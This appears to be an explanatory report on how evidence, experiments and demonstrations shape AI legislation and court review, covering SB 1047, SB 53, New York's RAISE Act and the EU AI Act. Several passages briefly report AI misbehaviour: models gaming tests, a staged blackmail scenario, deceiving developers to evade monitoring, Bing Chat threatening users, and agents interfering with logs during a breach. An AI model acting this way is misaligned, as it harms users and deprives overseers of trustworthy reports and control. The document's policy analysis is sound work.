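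The Senate hearing can't explain SB 243's passage either, because the bill was introduced in January 2025 and the legislature passed it a few days before the parents testified in Washington. Garcia had campaigned for it in California, so her account may well have helped. Amendments had also weakened the bill enough that Common Sense Media withdrew its support. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, had an easier path than SB 1047, partly because it drew on a report by experts Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing the earlier bill in 2024.

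Victims seem to weaken the opposition. Politicians find it hard to tell a grieving parent that a problem is speculative, and few want to defend a chatbot that talks to a child about suicide. A future pandemic has no identifiable victims yet, and lobbyists can dispute whether there will ever be any. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order meant to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considered burdensome. He told officials to draft a federal law that would override many state rules, with an exception for lawful child-safety protections but none for laws about catastrophic risk.

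## Experiments on how legislators respond to evidence

Megan Garcia and Dario Amodei spoke at different hearings about different harms, so the hearing records can't show whether her story moved senators more than his forecast did. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning legislators to receive different kinds of evidence. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the evidence or from chance.

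### Stories and facts by email

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office got one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

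Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control group and expert information by 28 percent, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). The two effects were similar. If 5 percent of control offices had engaged (a made-up figure), the difference would be about seven offices out of 2,400.

An office counted as engaged if someone there, possibly an aide, clicked on a link to more material, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Nobody measured what the legislators believed afterward or how they voted, so the experiment shows only that a story can get the attention of a legislator's office as effectively as a fact sheet can.

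The email about ethics did as well as the one about competition. Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on AI, which suggests that outreach works best early. The emails went out a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the effects could be smaller now that legislators hear about AI constantly.

### Briefings and cosponsorship

Cosponsoring a bill publicly attaches a legislator's name to it, which is a much greater commitment than a click. Zelizer (2018) tested whether briefings lead to cosponsorship in *Legislating while Learning*. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer worked for a caucus on veterans' issues in an unnamed Southern legislature and gave the briefings in person.

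The first experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 real bills about veterans. Each legislator got a one-on-one briefing on four randomly chosen bills, with a short written report on the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 1.1 to 9.6).

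This is strong evidence that information can change what legislators do, but the conditions were unusually favorable. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, so the briefings filled a gap. Politicians also rarely want to oppose veterans. A legislator who sees a demonstration of dangerous AI will probably also hear from several lobbyists, some of whom will say the danger is exaggerated.

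One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error. Legislators briefed on that bill were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it, although its sponsor had fixed the error by the time of the vote. The legislators seem to have paid attention to what the briefing said instead of backing whatever bill it mentioned. But this is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out afterward, and the drop in cosponsorship could be due to chance.

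The briefings worked mainly on legislators who had tended to cosponsor other bills by the same sponsor. They had little effect on the rest, which widened the gap between likely supporters and likely opponents. A demonstration might similarly turn sympathetic members into cosponsors without converting any opponents.

In a second experiment, with 81 legislators and 16 more bills, an advocate from a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings. The advocate seems to have had very little effect. If the same is true of AI, a campaign group's demonstration may persuade fewer legislators than the same demonstration by a caucus's own staff. But the difference could also be due to the individuals who gave the briefings.

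Most of the legislators shared office suites, often with friends, which let Zelizer measure how far the information spread. Across both experiments, briefing a legislator on a bill raised their cosponsorship by 4.5 points, briefing only an officemate raised it by 3.5 points, and briefing both raised it by 11.8 points. The members who missed Anthropic's Mythos session in May 2026 may therefore have been influenced by colleagues who saw it.

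In Zelizer's third experiment, legislators discussed some bills as a group. The discussions raised support most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's, which is a good argument for bipartisan sessions if the aim is to win over opponents.

### Whether officials follow expert findings

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Democrats and others suited Republicans. Lee compared officials who saw the findings with officials who didn't, and also the same officials' answers before and after seeing them. In both comparisons, officials moved toward the evidence, even when it was unwelcome to their party.

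Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the study "nearly perfectly replicable". This makes calculation errors unlikely, but it doesn't show that officials would act on their survey answers. Lee also used findings that experts had already established. Predictions about what AI will make possible in three years are much less certain, and officials may reasonably give them less weight.

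Another survey varied the strength of the evidence. Its 232 participants were elected local officials, who saw either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies, such as rent control and cash assistance. The strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it, according to Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*

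This seems to conflict with the success of the stories that Schiff and Schiff emailed, but the two experiments measured different things. A story about one man's wrongful arrest may get someone to click on a link without changing their mind about a law. Another possible explanation is that the weak evidence was dull. For cash assistance, it was a local news story about a small program in Birmingham, Alabama. A more shocking anecdote might have had a larger effect.

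The officials who responded may also care more about evidence than most officials do. The researchers drew them from a database of more than 15,000 people, and an official with no interest in research is unlikely to fill in a researcher's questionnaire.

### Misreading a table

Christensen and Moynihan write that politicians often interpret information to fit their political identities, for example by playing down whatever doesn't support the conclusion they want. An experiment in Denmark shows that this tendency can be strong.

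In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councilors, and 954 took part. Some saw made-up figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, which worked out to 84 percent for one and 75 percent for the other, and had to say which school had done better. Others got a similar question about road maintenance. When the schools or road maintenance suppliers were labeled only A and B, about three-quarters of the councilors answered correctly.

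The researchers then labeled one supplier public and the other private, a distinction Danish politicians often argue about. Councilors whose views on privatization best fit the figures were right an estimated 84 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 38 to 61 percent for those whose views conflicted most with the figures. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

More evidence didn't correct this bias. In a further test, councilors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five sets of figures that all favored the same provider. When the private provider had done better, going from one set to five widened the gap in correct answers between the strongest supporters and opponents of privatization from 28 to 50 points, mostly because the supporters got better at reading the figures. The pattern was similar but less certain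 when the public provider had done better.

Ordinary Danes misread the figures to a similar extent, so experience in office doesn't seem to help politicians read them much better. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that American officials knew more political facts than the public but were just as divided by party over them.

The American officials in Lee's survey accepted unwelcome findings, while the Danish councilors misread them. The format may explain the difference, because Lee gave the officials experts' conclusions, while the Danes had to work out the answer from raw numbers. A sentence saying that most parents preferred the private school is harder to misread than a table that implies it. Anyone who shows legislators a model's success rate should therefore also say plainly how it compares with the baseline.

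### When AI becomes a party issue

Danish councilors had firm views on privatization, but few American legislators had firm views on AI in 2021. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators that winter, about 2 percent of those they emailed. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties agreed less about what to do:

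| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

Most of these legislators already agreed that AI was risky (first row), so a demonstration that convinced all of them would have changed little there. They would still have disagreed about whether the government or the industry should deal with the risk.

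Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, the bill concerned software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. A lawyer opposing it called biased software "a theoretical potential problem" and the bill a "solution in search of a problem". A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union then described a real lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested.

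This example shows one way to answer the objection that a harm is only theoretical. The lawsuit showed that the same government had already had trouble with similar technology, though the case didn't concern pretrial release. Still, the testimony probably wasn't the main reason the bill passed unanimously. The bill's sponsor had dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, leaving mainly a duty to disclose how it worked. The bail industry, which stood to lose business if the software led judges to release more people without bail, had also helped draft the bill.

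In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after hearings with no academic witnesses. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting face recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have helped, but the insurance industry had strongly opposed the first bill, while only two witnesses opposed the second. All four laws passed, so we can't tell from them how often party conflict stops a bill from passing. Jacobson and colleagues think bipartisan agreement on AI has become harder to reach since 2022, as lobbying has become better organized and legislators have moved from disclosure rules to stricter ones.

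### Making a distant risk feel close

A demonstration is more vivid than a written report, but the best recent experiments on vividness tested members of the public, not legislators. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a demonstration. Participants told an AI system about their lives, and it began a story in which a policy problem affected them personally. They continued the story for about six minutes while the system suggested phrases. Other participants read a story by a professional writer or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

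One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the professional story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

Policy views shifted much more on satellites than on science funding. Compared with reading the professional story, personal writing raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile. It raised support for science funding by only 0.16 standard deviations, to about the 56th percentile, with no clear gain over writing about something unrelated. Even that small difference may not be due to vividness, because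 the professional story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, not about a long wait for a specialist.

Prior knowledge may explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, personal writing changed the policy views of people who knew little about the subject but had almost no effect on everyone else's. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested vivid writing on a familiar subject, climate change. They gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases supposedly from the parent's own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations.

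By this reasoning, a demonstration should most influence legislators who have barely thought about the danger. Early demonstrations would therefore be especially powerful, but also especially risky if they mislead, because the audience knows too little to object. The experiments with personal stories and letters did not test whether people ended up with a more accurate idea of the risk, and a story about an impossible cyberattack might have felt just as close.

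### Testing a live demonstration

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment in which legislators watched a live demonstration, though older or unpublished ones may exist. Such an experiment would be feasible.

Researchers could offer state legislators a 15-minute briefing on AI and randomly divide those who accept into three groups. The first group would watch a model respond to a dangerous request. The second would spend the 15 minutes reading about the same result, with the same presenter. Both groups would learn how many attempts it took and what a person with a search engine had managed. The third group would get its briefing after the legislative session ended. Researchers should assign the groups after legislators accept, because those who agree to a briefing are probably more interested in AI than those who refuse. Legislators who share an office suite should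 be in the same group, since officemates influenced each other in Zelizer's study.

The demonstrations should vary too. Half could feature an attack plan that experts had judged workable, and the other half an equally frightening plan that experts had judged useless. Presenters would tell the audience the experts' verdict each time. Comparing the reactions would show how much of the response was to shock alone.

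A week later, and again after three months, researchers would ask all three groups how likely a beginner would be to produce a workable plan with the model and without it. Experts could grade a large batch of beginners' plans to roughly estimate the true likelihoods. Comparing the legislators' answers with these estimates would show whether the demonstration had improved their accuracy or just made them more afraid.

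Cosponsorship is public, so researchers could measure it even for legislators who ignored the follow-up questions, but they would need a large sample. If 10 percent of the third group would cosponsor a related bill anyway, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 15 percent would require about 680 legislators in each group. That is roughly 2,000 in total, nearly four times the membership of Congress. Zelizer's method would reduce the number of legislators needed. Randomly assigning 500 legislators to groups separately for each of four topics, each with its own bill, would yield about as many observations.

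A change in beliefs would be easier to detect. If every member of Congress took part, an experiment with three equal groups could detect a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, a little over half the effect of personal writing on views about satellites.

Presenters could run a simpler experiment with the demonstrations they already give. If NCITE showed its jailbroken models to all of Congress, for example, some offices would have to see them before others. NCITE could draw the order by lot at almost no cost, and the offices still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

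## How much proof lawmakers and courts require before a harm occurs

Better demonstrations could give legislators a more accurate idea of a danger, but legislators would still have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

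Waiting is harder to defend because it does not reliably lead to better evidence. Bengio and colleagues also found that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them.

### Whether to demand proof first

In September 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that posed by existing tools such as search engines.

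They also proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain ability. Transformer, an AI news site, noted that this closely resembles "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, but they also have to agree on a test that would show it has arrived.

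Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding proof before acting can preserve the conditions that keep proof scarce. AI companies hold much of the evidence and often have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because plaintiffs could use the documents against them.

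Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rules. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do, while *process regulation* governs how they do it, for example by making them assess risks and report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. They listed 15 process rules that would produce evidence about AI. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had nine of them fully in place and the United States had one.

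This is a strong argument for reporting rules, and Bommasani's group barely disputes it. In their paper, they favored incident reporting and said that transparency requirements would make risks easier to analyze. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes where researchers around the world agree, also supported "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers.

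Neither paper explains when lawmakers should go further, which is the harder question. Bommasani's group doesn't say what would meet a "high" standard. Casper and colleagues say little about when a substantive rule would be justified, even though process rules don't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. They also call the risk of burdening the wrong companies with paperwork "practically negligible", which is too dismissive if the paperwork is extensive and the company is small.

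Critics compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and point out that five of the 17 researchers had business ties that the 2024 paper did not disclose. The disclosure complaint is fair, but the tobacco comparison is weaker, because people also ask for more evidence when a proposed law is bad. By 1965, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas trials of whether AI helps with biology have given mixed results.

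### A bill about harms that had not happened

California had this argument over SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. An early version exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

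The bill's "reasonably exclude" standard put the burden of proof on the developer. Opponents objected in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that it applied the precautionary principle and would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. That exaggerates what the standard means, but the worry had some basis, because Kaur's calculations show that ruling out a rare harm can take tens of thousands of test prompts.

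Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that August. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring "demonstrable" ones such as discrimination and misinformation. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or dangerous weapons. She also objected that the bill relied on standardized safety tests that did not exist yet.

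The absence of a past catastrophe is weak evidence that none is coming, since the first one will have no precedent. Her point about testing was stronger, because a company can't confidently comply with a safety duty if nobody knows how to measure safety.

According to Bustamante, Wiener weakened the bill that month by removing a proposed regulator and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the bill's limits on releasing models "the bare minimum" Californians should expect.

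Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he insisted that any solution rest on "empirical evidence and science", without saying how much evidence he wanted.

Newsom devoted much of his message to the bill's scope, objecting that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. The first objection is a reason to broaden the bill rather than to wait. In a statement released by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

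### What California counted as evidence

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, who had led the paper calling for a high standard, was one of the report's two lead writers. The group wrote that lawmakers could use historical comparisons, simulations and red-teaming as evidence, in addition to harms people have already observed (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

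The report draws an analogy to nuclear weapons, since nobody has to watch one explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The principle is right, but the example makes prediction look easier than it is for AI. Physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, and they still tested one in 1945 before using it. The report itself says that AI evaluation lacks rigorous science.

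Bommasani and colleagues also found that evidence of some serious risks had grown since the veto. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added safeguards because it could not rule out that a model would help novices make weapons. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, so the report recommended a "trust but verify" policy with more disclosure, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations.

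Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on these recommendations. Staged tests featured prominently in the legislature's case for the bill. In a July 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited the blackmail scenario, the chess experiment and GPT-4's attempt to hire a worker through TaskRabbit. It also described a class at MIT in which students using chatbots took an hour to identify four pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

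The committee acknowledged that the models had misbehaved in research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger. But it left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4, and didn't say what the students could have found in an hour with a search engine. It also cited an AI system that proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours, but that system was a specialized drug-design program, far too small for the bill to cover.

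The committee asked whether AI adds to the risk from older technology. It answered that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while an advanced model could guide that person in making a new one. It cited no trial to support this answer, and the results of the 153-person laboratory trial were still months away.

### How the remedy shrank

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the vetoed bill, the July draft with the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's amendments, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as enacted:

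| | SB 1047 | SB 53, July draft | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed if the developer published its reasons | Allowed, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Shutting a model down | Developers must be able to | Developers must say whether they can | No specific rule |
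| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model | Not yet decided | $1 million |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047 even though the evidence had grown in the meantime, so the strength of the evidence did not decide how strict the law would be. SB 53 was probably milder both because disclosure rules need less proof than limits on release, a distinction Casper draws, and because companies fought the milder bill less.

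California's signed law leaves out some of what alarmed people in demonstrations. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from another source. In 2023, Mark Zuckerberg made much the same objection to Tristan Harris's demonstration, that the information was already public.

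Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behavior. This exception means nobody would have to report the blackmail experiment, which helped make the case for the law. The exception is sensible because companies might run fewer such tests if they had to report each one that elicited deception.

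The July 2025 draft would probably have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, because it covered a loss of control that damaged property. Under the signed law, a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury to be reportable. OpenAI might still have had to report the breach because its agents interfered with logs, but only if this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which lawyers could argue either way. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

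SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. But it provides no systematic way to verify that they do, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence. According to the group, which campaigns for stricter rules, Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

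The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymized summary of incidents, which should give some idea of how much evidence the law produces.

### New York, Europe and the House of Lords

New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which is a complaint about drafting rather than a lack of evidence.

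The amended law, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, drops the ban and closely follows California's. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

However, New York gives rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be able to respond to better evidence without waiting for the legislature to pass another bill. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress could override both states' laws, and the White House was urging it to do so in March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

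The European Union requires less proof before imposing more demanding duties. Its AI Act defines *systemic risk* to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or society, so nobody has to show that the harm has occurred. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to prove otherwise, and regulators can designate other models based on their abilities or number of users.

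Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

As Newsom and others have pointed out, the amount of computing used to train a model is a crude substitute for evidence of danger. But a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

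In February 2024, the communications committee of Britain's House of Lords took the unusual step of estimating how likely an AI catastrophe was. It judged that AI was not likely to cause thousands of British deaths and tens of billions in damage within three years, but it could not rule this out. The committee was troubled that there were no agreed warning signs, and asked what is now the AI Security Institute to publish some as an immediate priority.

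This forecast was clearer than most that witnesses give legislators, because it had a deadline and a rough measure of harm. It has held up so far, with about two months left before the deadline. The report was advisory and created no legal duties. A year later, Casper and colleagues still described Britain's approach to AI regulation as non-statutory.

### When courts ask for evidence

A US legislature usually doesn't have to prove anything to a court about a future harm. If a law regulates ordinary business and burdens no fundamental right, judges ask only whether legislators could have had a rational reason for it. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said such a law could be based on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

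Judges look much harder at laws that restrict speech. If a law applies regardless of what people are saying, they usually apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important government interest and a law that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. If it targets particular content, they usually apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

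The leading case on legislative predictions is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. In 1992, Congress made cable companies carry local broadcast stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise lose viewers and advertising and might fail. When the case first reached the Supreme Court in 1994, nobody had shown that stations were going bankrupt. The main opinion said that courts should defer substantially to Congress's predictions, but that the harms had to be "real, not merely conjectural". The Court sent the case back for more evidence.

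Eighteen months of further fact-finding produced tens of thousands of pages. In 1997, the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority asked only whether Congress's prediction was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, not whether it was right. It wrote that Congress was "under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs". The burden also turned out to be small, since about 94 percent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming.

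In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California tried to use this reasoning to defend its ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state argued that legislators could rely on a predictive judgment and did not have to prove that the games caused harm. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the ban targeted the content of speech. It held that California bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

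The state's studies were fairly weak. They mostly found correlations and small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. One of the researchers had found effects of about the same size from cartoons. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that judges are poorly placed to settle a dispute among experts and that the Court should have deferred to the legislature. His argument is good when the experts are closely divided, but accepting it would also let legislators restrict almost any speech that a few studies linked to harm.

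### TikTok and the classified briefings

On March 7, 2024, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard a classified briefing from security officials about TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The same day, they voted 50 to 0 for a bill to force ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The House passed it six days later.

The secret evidence did not convince everyone who had access to it. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that nothing in a briefing she attended was unique to TikTok, which amounts to asking how TikTok compared with other platforms. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also voted against the bill, but his objection did not depend on the evidence. He thought shutting down media platforms was something America's adversaries did.

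Congress passed a revised version in April, and TikTok sued. The government said China might use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users or manipulate what they saw. It acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated the app's content in the United States.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. It applied intermediate scrutiny and relied on the danger to users' data. The Court held that the government could reasonably infer that China might use ByteDance to get that data, even if it had not yet done so. The public record supported that inference with evidence that Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data and that China had collected data on Americans in other ways.

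The justices said they decided the case on the public record, without using the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this because TikTok's lawyers had never been allowed to see that evidence and could not have responded to it. Closed briefings may have helped pass the law, but the government had to defend it in court with public evidence.

### Fake candidates in California

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used a clone of her voice. California Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal and signed two bills on election deepfakes that September. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election material if it was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such material.

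Kohls sued, and on October 2 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked nearly all of AB 2839. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections and that deepfakes posed real risks. But the law covered speech that might cause harm as well as speech that already had, and it required parodies to carry a label so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen. Mendez thought the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false videos with true information.

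In August 2025, Mendez struck down both laws. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Better evidence that deepfakes change elections would not have changed the ruling on AB 2655. It might not have changed the ruling on AB 2839 either, because a law that also restricts parody can be unconstitutional even when the harm it targets is proven.

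### How an AI safety law might fare

These cases suggest that the right a law burdens matters more to a court than the size of the harm the law aims to prevent. Legislators can reason that a small chance of a huge loss justifies a burdensome rule, but judges don't normally multiply probability by severity. They first decide how closely to examine the law, and that largely determines how much proof they require.

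National security is a partial exception to courts' demand for proof of harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by teaching them to use international law peacefully. Like California's video game law, the ban applied to speech because of its content, but the Court deferred to the government's view that such help could free up resources for violence. It said that conclusions in this area often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". Courts would probably defer more to the government on a law against AI help with biological weapons than on one against misinformation.

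A duty to secure a laboratory or pay for damage would usually count as ordinary business regulation, which legislators can base on a prediction. A ban on publishing a model that anyone can download is harder to classify. Its opponents would argue that publishing a model is speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it is.

Disclosure rules, which Casper and colleagues consider the easy case, can also face legal challenges because they force companies to speak. In September 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The information SB 53 requires is more technical, which should make the law easier to defend. But an inexpensive disclosure rule could still need more justification in court than an expensive safety duty that doesn't involve speech.

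When a court does want evidence, it needs a written record. The House Homeland Security Committee's closed session in April 2026 may have persuaded members to restrict jailbroken models, but a government lawyer defending such a law could cite little from it beyond press accounts. The GAO's November report would be much more useful, since it describes a method, a time limit and experts' opinions of the plans. A challenger would ask the GAO for a comparison with a search engine, which the report's summary omits.
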